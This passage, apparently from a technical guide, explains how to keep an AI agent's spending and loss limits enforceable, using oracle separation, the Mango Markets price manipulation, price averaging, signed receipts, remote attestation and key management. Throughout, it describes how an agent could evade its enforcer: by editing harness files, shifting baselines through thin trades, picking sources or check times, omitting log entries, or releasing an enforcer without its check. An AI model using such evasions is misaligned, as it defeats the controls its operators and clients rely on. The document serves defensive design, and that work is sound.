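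For example, let α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 3, and suppose an agent expects to process 100 invoices. A forecast of 100 earns 200 points, while forecasts of 80 and 120 both earn 180. If the agent is uncertain how many it will process, these values make its median estimate the best forecast. Other values favour a higher or lower forecast, so the company has to choose them carefully.

The scheme fails if the company uses an honest forecast to set a stricter target next year, because the ratchet effect then returns. It also assumes that somebody else counts the invoices and that the agent tries to maximise these points. An operator can pay a customer or a supplier, but an AI agent pursues whatever its training has made it pursue, and points in a deployment contract may have little effect on that. Such payments are more likely to work on the company that supplies or runs the agent than on the agent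 itself.

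## Keeping the data source separate from the agent

Because rewards for accuracy may not make an AI agent honest, the company in the running example also needs facts that don't come from the agent. Its broker knows what the account is worth, and its bank knows what the agent has paid. An outside supplier of facts like these is called an oracle.

Oracle separation means that the agent can neither command nor profitably influence the party that supplies a fact to the enforcer. The word "profitably" is needed because any agent that trades affects prices. An order that moves a share price by a tiny fraction of a cent is harmless if the agent can't gain more from the move than it pays to cause it.

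"Oracle" has two other meanings in this field. In software testing, an oracle is any means of checking whether a program's output is correct, such as a file of expected answers. In AI safety, it is an AI system that only answers questions.

### Four conditions

Whether a source is separate from an agent depends on four conditions, each of which the company can test:

- Separate write access: the agent can't change the source's data or software. A tester using the agent's account should fail at every attempt to do so.
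- Separate credentials: no password or key within the agent's reach gives control of the source. A tester should collect every credential on the agent's machine and try each one.
- Separate inputs: the source doesn't get its facts from the agent, or from anything the agent can cheaply change. A tester can trace one figure back to its origin and list the agent's possible effects on it.
- Separate incentives: the source doesn't gain from an error that helps the agent. The company can work out who would be better off if the figure were 10% too high or too low.

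In the running example, the harness fails the write-access test for all four limits because the agent can edit the harness's files. The table lists better sources and the condition each is most likely to fail.

| Limit | Better source | Condition most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below peak | The broker's valuation of the account | Inputs: the agent's orders can move the price of a rarely traded holding |
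| $500 in 24 hours | The bank's list of payments, including pending ones | Inputs: purchases on credit don't appear until the company pays for them |
| Two hours | A timer on the enforcer's own machine | Credentials: the agent may find an administrator's password |
| 5% more errors than staff | A random sample of staff work, marked by a manager | Incentives: the manager may get a bonus for automating the work |

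Some of these problems are easy to fix. The company can forbid purchases on credit, and somebody with no stake in the automation project can mark the invoices. The enforcer should have its own read-only login at the broker, and the agent's login should let it trade but not change the account's settings. The broker also has some incentive to misstate the account, because it earns commissions only while the agent keeps trading, but it would probably lose far more by doing so.

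Inputs are the hardest to separate, as a cryptocurrency exchange discovered in 2022.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets let its users borrow against their holdings. In the notation for relative limits, m was the amount borrowed and b was the value of the collateral. The ratio m/b had to stay below a set level, so a higher b allowed more borrowing. Mango took its prices from an oracle that averaged prices on three other exchanges.

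On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used this arrangement to withdraw about $114 million. The US derivatives regulator describes the trades in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023):

1. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts at Mango and put $5 million into each.
2. One account bet about $19 million that Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise. The other took the opposite side of the same bet. It could lose no more than its $5 million deposit.
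3. In less than 30 minutes, Eisenberg bought large amounts of MNGO on all three exchanges that fed the oracle.
4. The rising price increased the value of the first account's bet to more than $200 million. Eisenberg borrowed $114 million against it, which was almost everything Mango had available to lend.
5. Eisenberg stopped buying, and MNGO fell to about $0.02. At that price the bet had lost about $9.5 million, more than the deposit behind it, so the loan had almost no collateral.

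| Market | MNGO price before | Price at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1 | About $0.04 | $0.13 |
| Exchange 2 | About $0.04 | $0.45 |
| Exchange 3 | About $0.04 | $0.91 |
| Mango Markets | About $0.04 | $0.54 |

Moving these prices cost Eisenberg little compared with what he gained, because MNGO traded thinly and Mango had allowed his bet to grow far beyond the market that priced it. On Exchange 2, he paid a little over $75,000 for about a million tokens, and the price rose more than tenfold. That exchange normally traded about 3 million tokens a day, while the bet at Mango covered more than 400 million, so each one-cent rise added over $4 million to the bet's value.

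The complaint does not allege that Eisenberg broke into the oracle or altered any exchange's records. The oracle reported prices at which people had really traded. Eisenberg was separated from the oracle's write access and credentials, but his purchases affected the prices it used, which makes this a case of baseline shifting. A signature on each price would have been valid, and a second ledger of his actions would have listed the purchases without showing what MNGO was worth.

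The agent in the running example could do the same on a small scale. Suppose its account is worth $108,500, the floor is $108,000, and the account includes 10,000 shares of a small firm at $5 each. The agent buys another 100 shares at $5.20, paying $20 more than it would have at $5. If the broker values shares at the latest trade, the account's value rises by $2,000, and the agent can now lose $2,500 before it has to stop, instead of $500.

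### What the courts have decided

Eisenberg called the scheme a "successful and legal trading strategy", but a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud but only vacated the two commodities convictions, because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had lied to Mango. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's view that "the platform automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge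 found no evidence that its "borrow" button obliged anyone to repay.

In an appeal brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors replied that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. The appeal appears to be still pending in early December 2026. Another judge, Jessica Clarke, has reasoned similarly. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she compared Eisenberg's case with that of two brothers who made about $25 million by exploiting trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. Clarke acquitted both on 16 November 2026 because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation.

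These rulings don't make it lawful to manipulate a price that feeds an oracle. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and did not treat Mango's code as an excuse. But an operator whose own meter accepts a bad price can't count on a fraud conviction afterwards. Mango's developers were still pursuing some of the money in a $47 million civil suit, which they filed in January 2023 according to Law360's *Mango Labs, LLC v. Eisenberg*.

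### Averaging prices over time

One common defence is to use an average price over a period instead of the latest price. If the normal price is P and somebody holds it at P′ for a time d, the average over a window of length W becomes

P + (P′ − P) × d/W

If MNGO had stood at $0.54 for a full 30 minutes, a one-hour average would have risen to $0.29, still seven times the normal price, and a 24-hour average to only about $0.05.

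To bring a 24-hour average up to $0.54, Eisenberg would have had to hold that price for a whole day, or push it to about $24 for half an hour. His purchases on Exchange 2 cost about $4,000 a minute, so buying there at that rate for a day would have cost about $5.7 million, which is still small compared with $114 million. But a spike lasting all day would have given other holders of MNGO time to sell, making the price harder to hold up, and given Mango's operators time to intervene.

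The drawback is delay. If the company's account suddenly loses 30% of its value and stays there, a 24-hour average takes eight hours to fall by 10%, and the agent would keep trading during that time when it should have stopped.

The enforcer can avoid this delay by using the lower of the latest price and the average. A brief spike then barely raises the account's measured value, while a crash lowers it at once. However, the recorded peak misses short-lived highs, which slightly loosens the loss limit, and anyone who can briefly push the price down can stop the agent.

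### Taking the median of several sources

A single false price can move the mean by any amount, but it can move the median of three prices only within the range of the other two. If two sources report $100 and a third reports $400, the mean is $200, but the median is still $100. With an odd number of sources, n, somebody has to corrupt (n + 1)/2 of them to set the median at will, which means two out of three or three out of five.

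A median would not have protected Mango, because Eisenberg moved the price on all three exchanges. The median of the peak prices was $0.45 and the mean was about $0.50, both more than 11 times the normal price.

The disagreement between the exchanges would have been a better warning, since the highest peak was seven times the lowest. An enforcer can refuse to act whenever its sources differ by more than, say, 10%, but then one faulty source can stop everything. A plain median avoids that problem but reacts late to real news, because it follows only after the price has changed at most of the sources. Some assets, such as the private contract in the company's account, also have only one source.

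Counting sources is useful only if they fail independently. Suppose each of five sources has a 5% chance of being wrong on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong at once is about 0.12%. But if three of the five copy their prices from the same provider, an error by that provider corrupts the median, and the chance rises to 5%, about 43 times higher.

Shared providers are easy to miss because the websites, company names and signing keys may differ. The company should ask each source where its figures come from and compare the sources' old records. If two sources have published the same wrong number or stopped updating in the same minute, they probably share a provider and should count as one.

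### Limiting the change per update

An enforcer can also limit how far a price can move in one update. With a limit of 5%, the price Mango used would have needed 54 updates to rise from $0.04 to $0.54. That would have taken 54 minutes if the oracle updated once a minute, but less than a minute if it updated every second. The operator therefore has to set the limit per hour or per day and work out the total change it allows.

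A slow enough manipulation stays within any such limit, as with the spending alert. The limit also rejects accurate prices when they change too quickly. If a holding suddenly loses half its value and the enforcer accepts a fall of at most 5% an hour, the enforcer's figure takes 14 hours to catch up.

The enforcer could pause the agent after any large price jump until a person has reviewed it, rather than use a price that may be wrong. Mango's operators paused the platform in response to the scheme, prosecutors said in their appeal, but by then the money was gone. An automatic pause after a 20% rise would have prevented most of the loss. However, it would also have frequently interrupted honest users, because small tokens often move that much for ordinary reasons.

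These three defences make a price harder to move. Mango could also have reduced the gain from moving it by limiting how much of any thinly traded asset counted as collateral. If it had counted bets on MNGO only up to 3 million tokens, about a day's trading on Exchange 2, a rise of 50 cents would have added about $1.5 million to what Eisenberg could borrow. The scheme might still have made a profit, but Mango would have lost a small fraction of $114 million. An absolute cap like this doesn't depend on the oracle's price, and it is probably the easiest protection to maintain for an agent with a small account.

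### When the agent chooses the source or the moment

Several honest sources can still produce a false baseline if the agent decides which one the enforcer uses. Suppose the agent may value its account with any of three approved price services, which normally differ by a few percent. It uses one that is 2% too low on the day of the peak and later switches to one that is 1% too high. If the account has really lost 12%, the recorded loss is

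1 − (0.88 × 1.01)/0.98 ≈ 9.3%

and the agent keeps trading below its floor. The enforcer should therefore choose the sources and use the same ones for the peak and for today's value.

Choosing when the account is checked can be just as useful to the agent. If the enforcer checks the account only when the agent submits an order, the agent can wait for a favourable price. Suppose the account is really below its floor, but random price movements lift it above in one check out of five. If the checks are independent, an agent that tries ten times has an 89% chance of passing at least once. To prevent this, the enforcer can read prices on its own schedule and, after a single reading below the floor, stop the agent until a manager releases it.

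*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a controller that selects which facts to check before an agent acts. The controller keeps a list of plausible situations and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them. For example, if a folder is marked disposable in an old note, colleagues may now keep shared results there, so the controller looks up who owns the folder before it lets the agent delete anything. It prioritizes checks that use few resources and could rule out the situations blocking an action.

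Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator without language models, aiming to keep unsafe actions below 5%.

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Episodes in which it declined to act | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Make one check at random, then act | 4.8% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 0% | 0.55 |

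Even a random check reduced unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8%, and choosing the check carefully produced a smaller further reduction. But nobody in the simulator was trying to avoid a revealing check, so the results show little about an agent that does.

The design also lets the agent propose checks, and a language model may help list the situations. In the main experiment, the list always included the true situation. If the true situation is missing with probability β, the limit on unsafe actions rises from the target rate α to as much as α + β. An agent that helps write the list may be able to increase β. For payments, the company should therefore fix some checks in advance, such as comparing a supplier's bank details with the original contract.

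### One company in every role

In many deployments, a single company runs the agent, the enforcer and the data feed. Ruan (2026) argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that no agent should plan its work, carry it out and also judge the result. Ruan proposes dividing these powers among independent branches, writing the rules into blockchain contracts and having a separate body verify results before they are released. The paper illustrates this system with a design for cross-border payments. Ruan works for the foundation that promotes the system and its token.

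The argument for dividing the roles is sound, but a company can get much of the benefit without a blockchain. It can run the feed under a separate cloud account, give the enforcer read-only access to it, and have different employees administer the feed and the agent. Separating the credentials needs the most care, because companies often have one administrator account that controls everything. A boundary inside one company can still fail, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026.

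Internal separation can also leave a problem with incentives. A company that trades its own money has good reason to want an accurate peak, because it bears the loss if the figure is wrong. But if it trades for clients, a peak that is too low keeps the agent running and the fees coming in, and the company's employees may share that interest. A developer that measures whether its own model is safe enough to sell has the same conflict of interest.

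For a limit that protects outsiders, at least one source should therefore be a party the company doesn't control. The clients could receive valuations directly from the broker, on dates the company doesn't choose, and compare them with the peak the enforcer uses. The broker already produces these figures, so this would cost little. No outside party already records an error rate, so the company would have to pay someone to do it, and that person would have a reason to keep the company happy.

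## Signatures and attestation: who holds the key

When a broker or a paid auditor supplies a baseline, the enforcer needs to know that the figure came from them. A signature can show this only if nobody else, least of all the agent, can use the signing key.

### Who signs

Recent projects put the key in very different places. The examples below come from a survey by Figuera, the designer of Sello.

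- The agent: in the Agent Passport System (2025–2026), the agent that carries out an action signs the receipt for it. Others can then tell which agent's key produced a record, but they have to trust that agent.
- The harness: Basu's tool receipts (2026) come from the software that runs the agent, which adds a keyed code to each one. This can expose a model that invents a tool's answer. It doesn't help if the agent or the operator controls the software.
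- A proxy run by the operator: a proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Pipelock (2026) runs one as a separate process and signs there, so the reader has to trust the operator but not the agent.
- The service the agent calls: in Sello (2026), a supplier signs a receipt for the order it received. The reader has to trust the supplier.
- Several parties jointly: Signet (2025–2026) added a second signature from the server that provides the tool. The reader has to trust that the two signers are not working together.
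- A public log with independent witnesses: witnesses are outsiders who sign the log's latest hash after checking that it extends the one they signed before. AgentROA (2026) sends its receipts to a public log, although a gateway under the operator's control signs them. The reader has to trust enough of the witnesses, and also whoever submits the entries.

If the company worries only about its agent, a proxy is probably enough, and the company can set one up without anyone else's cooperation. Clients who also distrust the company need a signature from someone the company doesn't control.

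A signed log can still leave out purchases. Zhao (2026) proved in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that giving an outsider copies of the log's hashes doesn't solve this. An auditor who has only the agent's own entries therefore can't confirm that the agent kept to its $500 limit.

Proving a violation is easier, because a single authenticated purchase of $600 would be enough, whatever else is missing. Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party leaves entries out but never invents any, so the auditor is worse off if the harness can also invent refunds.

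### A Sello receipt, step by step

Sello gives the owner of an agent a second account of what the agent did. Suppose the agent orders $60 of toner from a supplier that uses Sello.

1. The company, as the owner, creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the agent's authorization token, a digital pass that the agent shows to services. The token's issuer signs the whole token.
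2. The agent sends the token with its order. The supplier checks the issuer's signature and reads the owner's public key from the token. If the agent had swapped in another key, the signature would no longer match.
3. The supplier fills or refuses the order. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the reply.
4. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own secret key.
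5. The supplier sends the signed receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that the receipt is included.
6. Later, the company hashes the token and asks each log it trusts for receipts filed under that hash.
7. For each receipt, the company checks the log's address and the proof of inclusion. It then looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

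The agent never has the supplier's key, so it can't forge or alter a receipt even if it controls its harness. Encryption makes it safe to publish the receipt, although outsiders can still see which supplier signed it and which token hash it belongs to.

Receipts take little computing time. On Figuera's laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. These tests used a local stand-in for the public log, so they leave out network delays.

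A company cannot compute a spending total from basic receipts, because they contain a hash of each order, which doesn't reveal the price. Suppliers can include the price in an optional field, but the company would have to ask every supplier to do so.

Sello also treats two receipts as one event if they have the same supplier, token, action and hashes and fall within the same second. This stops a supplier from counting one sale twice, but it would also merge two genuine orders for the same toner unless the supplier's replies differ, for example in their order numbers.

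Receipts arrive after the purchase, so the enforcer can't rely on them to approve the next one. It can instead reserve the full price in advance and release money only when a receipt shows a lower price or a refund. A missing receipt then leaves the agent with less to spend, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing it. This works only for purchases that go through the enforcer.

### What Sello leaves open

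Some actions produce no receipt. If the agent buys from a seller outside the scheme, the company sees the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that certain services could send regular signals during a session, so that silence would reveal interference, but an operator could block the signals too. Sello does not yet include these signals.

The log can also return an incomplete answer. If it holds 20 of the agent's receipts and returns ten, all ten pass every check. The company could download the whole log and search it, or have suppliers publish in several logs. Figuera also proposes that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, so that a false answer could at least be proved later.

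The search method leaves another gap because receipts are filed by token. If the agent obtains a second token that the company doesn't know about, the company will never search for that token's receipts. The company therefore needs a list of every token from the issuer.

A single receipt doesn't protect against collusion, because a supplier working with the agent can sign for a $60 refund that it never paid. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from all the services involved in an action. For a refund, the company can check whether its bank received the money.

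Owners must also trust whoever signs the registry of public keys, because the signer could add a key for a supplier that does not exist. Owners may keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so it can take them a day to learn that a supplier has revoked a stolen key.

The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that adoption was zero, and hopes that laws, payment systems or customers who value receipts will change this. The EU AI Act may help less than it seems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

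*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a company loses access to the controls once the agents it deployed deal with other organisations. Sello would be most useful for actions that no bank already records, such as an agent deleting a customer's file at an outside service.

### Signed mandates

Under Racioppi's Mandato, suppliers only have to refuse direct connections from the agent. A manager signs a mandate that lists the tools the agent may use, the permitted values of their inputs, and any quota. For each kind of call, the mandate specifies whether the agent may go ahead alone, needs a person's confirmation, or may not act. Without using a language model, a proxy checks each call against the mandate and refuses any that no entry allows.

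The manager's signature covers the limit, θ, but not the baseline, b, which the operator holds. For example, a mandate might cap spending at $500, while the proxy tracks the amount already spent in a separate counter. The operator can reset that counter without changing the mandate or invalidating its signature.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but only in a mandate at least as narrow as its own. This rule alone doesn't stop copied budgets from adding up to more than the original, and how quotas behave under delegation is still an open design question. In August 2026, Racioppi was still building the system and gave a test plan but no results.

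Corrections to a baseline also need signed approval. In a worked example by Zhao, an agent sends an email after its chat window records that a user confirmed it. The firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to hold an approval naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server has none. Zhao therefore counts the email as a violation, although the user may have clicked "confirm".

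Similarly, a manager who corrects an account's peak value after a bad price pushed it up to $150,000 should sign a statement that names the account, the wrong value and the right one, $120,000. A note in the harness's log that "the manager approved a correction" proves little, and even a genuine approval without a figure would let the agent choose the new peak.

### Remote attestation and its list of approved values

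A signature shows which key produced it but not which program was using the key. If someone removes the loss check from the enforcer, the altered program can still sign with the same key. Remote attestation lets another party check which program a machine has loaded.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document also known as RFC 9334, define the roles involved. In the running example, they could be as follows:

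- Attester: the machine that runs the enforcer. Its hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads, and signs the hash.
- Verifier: a service that checks this evidence and reports the result.
- Relying party: the bank, which acts on the result by accepting payments only from an approved enforcer.
- Endorser: usually the chip maker, which vouches for the hardware and its signing key.
- Reference value provider: whoever supplies the list of approved hashes.

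*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks on the evidence. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the hash must match a trusted list, and the nonce must be fresh.

The reference value provider certifies a baseline by supplying the approved hash of a program. Attestation compares this reference value with the measured value, which is the hash of the running program. A machine can prove that its program has a particular hash, but somebody else has to decide that this is the right program.

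If the company's agent also writes software, and the release system adds the hash of each new version to the approved list, the agent could release an enforcer without the loss check. That enforcer would still pass attestation. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change the reference values, which here are the approved hashes. A draft standard in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible providers of these values. A company that provides its own should require a person the agent can't impersonate to approve them.

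A verifier can compute the expected hash from published source code without relying on a provider. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The filter and the agent ran in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measured the filter before the agent was loaded, and each signed statement also contained a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer.

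The checks caught all ten attempts to alter the filter's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the answer. Responses and filtering took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, or roughly $138 instead of $7 for a 30-day month. The company could afford that for an enforcer guarding a $120,000 account, but it would have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly.

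Jin and colleagues stress that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. In their test, the content filter recognised only 54% of unsafe material. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the filter without changing its measured hash. An enforcer should therefore have its own environment.

The hash also doesn't cover the program's data. An approved enforcer that starts with last week's peak will pass attestation, unless a monotonic counter reveals that the peak is old. It will also pass if the agent's price tool sends it false prices.

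Some researchers want to attest more than code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions meet constraints derived from its authorised job. This could reveal misconduct that a code hash can't, but somebody then has to certify the constraints as another reference.

### Fresh evidence

A correct attestation can be out of date. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to judge its age:

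- Timestamps: the attester signs the time along with the evidence. This requires a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments don't have inside them.
- Nonces: the attester signs the verifier's nonce along with the evidence, which proves a recent signature but not recent values.
- Epoch identifiers: one distributor regularly sends the same new value to everyone, who can use it until the next one arrives. This saves work when there are many machines, but an attacker who delays the values can make old evidence look current.

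When an enforcer runs for weeks, a recent signature may cover an old measurement. If the hardware hashes the program only when it loads, an attacker can later change the program in memory without changing the hash. Requiring a new attestation before every payment would catch a restart with different software, but not this attack. Producing an attestation took Jin and colleagues about 98 milliseconds, so a dozen purchases a day would add little more than a second in total.

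An attester can also keep a verifier's result and show it to several relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. The result then needs an expiry time, because the machine may have changed since the check.

Verifiers can misjudge whether an attestation is fresh. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a problem with nonces in Veraison, open-source software for checking attestations. A company can test for this by sending its verifier an old attestation, which the verifier should reject.

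Physical attacks published in 2025 weakened the guarantees of some protected hardware. These attacks matter more when the suspect is the operator, who can open the machine, than when it is an AI agent with no physical access. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may choose to trust only devices in a secure place.

### Planning for a stolen key

All these arrangements fail if someone steals the right key, so the company needs a way to limit the damage and recover. The Update Framework, or TUF, was developed to protect software updates from 2009 onwards, and much of it suits baselines. It divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

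- Root: names the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline.
- Targets: signs the hashes of the files that clients may accept.
- Snapshot: signs a list of the current version numbers of the targets role's records.
- Timestamp: regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot. Its key has to be online, but a thief can do little with it alone.

The snapshot prevents someone from mixing records of different ages. In the running example, suppose the loss limit and the limit on single holdings use separate records of the peak. An agent could present an old peak of $110,000 for the loss limit and the current $120,000 for the holding limit. Both signatures would be valid, but the snapshot would show that the loss limit's record is out of date.

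A role can require several signatures. If each of three keys has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, requiring any two of them to sign reduces the yearly chance of a forgery from 2% to about 0.12%. Keeping all three keys on one server raises the chance back to 2%.

A new root file can replace the root keys only if it has enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, and its version number is exactly one higher than the old file's. A thief with too few of the old keys therefore can't replace them. If a thief has enough, the operator has to distribute new root keys some other way.

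Version numbers expose rollback here too, but they don't help if an attacker blocks every new file, so each file has an expiry time. If the company's certifier signs the peak every half hour and each statement expires after an hour, blocking the updates can keep an old peak in use for at most an hour. After that, the enforcer has to stop. It also needs a clock that the agent can't set back.

Sigstore's blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing the most controversial part of the framework because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for baselines, since a spending total can be out of date within minutes, while a program may stay unchanged for months.

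A thief with stolen signing keys can use version numbers to block genuine updates. If the current version is 57 and the thief signs version 1,000,000, clients will reject the genuine version 58 as old. TUF's remedy is to replace the stolen keys and have clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files. Deleting stored state can also erase an enforcer's record of a peak, so only the holders of the root keys should be able to order it.

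TUF forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. That rule is hard to apply here because no one can fetch an offline key every time an account reaches a new high. The company could let an online key raise the peak and require an offline key to lower it. A thief with the online key could not lower the floor, but could stop the agent by raising the peak, or hold the peak at $120,000 while the account grows to $140,000, which would leave the floor at $108,000 instead of $126,000.

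This division is less useful for a spending total, because a thief who stops the total from rising lets the agent spend without limit. The bank's own count of spending is safer.

### Which failures each arrangement catches

In the table below, we assume that the agent controls only its harness, except where the text names another suspect. We consider each arrangement alone, so a log without a trusted signer counts as one that anyone can write to. For attestation, we assume that an approved program keeps its signing key inside the protected environment.

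An agent that holds the signing key can easily change a record and sign it again. If someone else holds the key, a record changed by the agent no longer matches its signature. A witnessed log exposes changes made after a record is published, but not those made earlier.

Omissions are harder to catch. A proxy or an attested program can record only the calls that pass through it, a service can record only its own customers' activity, and a log contains only what somebody submits. A joint record also needs a signature from the agent's side, so the agent can prevent it by refusing to sign.

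Fabricating an event fails if the signer handles events itself, as a proxy, a service or an attested program does. It also fails in a joint record, because the other party would refuse to sign for an event that did not happen. A log does not prevent fabrication, because it records entries whether or not they are true.

To guard against backdating, a proxy or a service can date records with its own clock, and a joint signer can reject a wrong date. A log adds its own timestamp, which shows when a supposedly old record first appeared. An attested program can guard against backdating only if it has a trustworthy clock.

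A signature alone doesn't prevent rollback, where an old record is presented as the current one, because the old signature is still valid. An enforcer can ask a proxy, a service or a group of signers for the latest record and include a nonce in the request, which works if the responder's own storage is current. If the records are in a log, the enforcer has to obtain a recent witnessed hash and read every entry up to it. To detect rollback, an attested program needs a counter stored outside its own saved state.

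Whoever signs a record can sign conflicting versions of it for different parties. An agent, a proxy or a service can do this alone, but joint signers can do it only if all of them agree. Two copies of an approved program, started from different saved states, can also produce conflicting records that both pass attestation.

Witnesses prevent this if readers require enough of their signatures. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, two conflicting versions can both pass only if at least 2q − n witnesses sign both. With five witnesses, three have to cheat if readers require four signatures, but only one if they require three.

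Collusion means that the signer or the log's operator helps the agent. A single signer's signature gives no protection if that signer is dishonest. Joint signing protects against dishonest signers unless enough of them collude to produce a signature. Witnesses can expose an operator who rewrites the log, but not a dishonest service that submits a false entry. Attestation prevents the operator from secretly changing the program, but whoever controls the reference values can still approve a bad program.

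Most arrangements don't prevent a valid signature on false input, because a proxy, a log or an attested program passes on what it receives. A service has first-hand records of its own sales, but not of what the agent's account is worth. Joint signers help only if each obtains the fact separately, since they could otherwise all sign the same false price.

| Failure | Agent or harness signs | Operator's proxy signs | Receiving service signs | Several parties sign | Witnessed public log | Attested program signs |
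|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after publication | Yes |
| Omission | No | Only for calls through the proxy | Only for services that take part | No | No | Only for calls through the program |
| Fabrication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backdating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a trusted clock |
| Rollback | No | Only with a nonce and current storage | Only with a nonce and current storage | Only with a nonce and current storage | Only with a recent witnessed hash | Only with an outside counter |
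| Different versions for different parties | No | No | No | Unless all signers agree to it | Yes, with enough honest witnesses | No |
| Collusion | No | No | No | Until enough signers collude | Only against the log's operator | Only if the reference values are honest |
| True signature on false input | No | No | Only for the service's own facts | Only with separate sources | No | No |

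## Choosing, paying and checking the certifier

A certifier with a protected key and its own data can still sign a false figure to avoid losing business. Separate incentives are one of the four conditions of independence, and software can't provide them. They depend on who chooses the certifier, who pays it and who checks its work. The same is true for whoever supplies the approved hashes for attestation.

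### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

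*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these rules achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test another system in 2009 and 2010. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

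- Assignment: the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Re-checks: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically 10 days after the auditor.
- Bonuses: in the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

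Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants that were audited under the old system. Nobody warned those plants' auditors or used the results to set their pay, so the re-checks show how auditors normally behaved.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
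| Re-checkers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The false-report figures in the table are the share of readings that auditors put within the limit minus the share that re-checkers did. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while re-checkers found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported higher pollution when someone other than the audited company had chosen and paid it, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

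The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for large violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

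The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checks the readings, and even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to auditors if plants still choose them.

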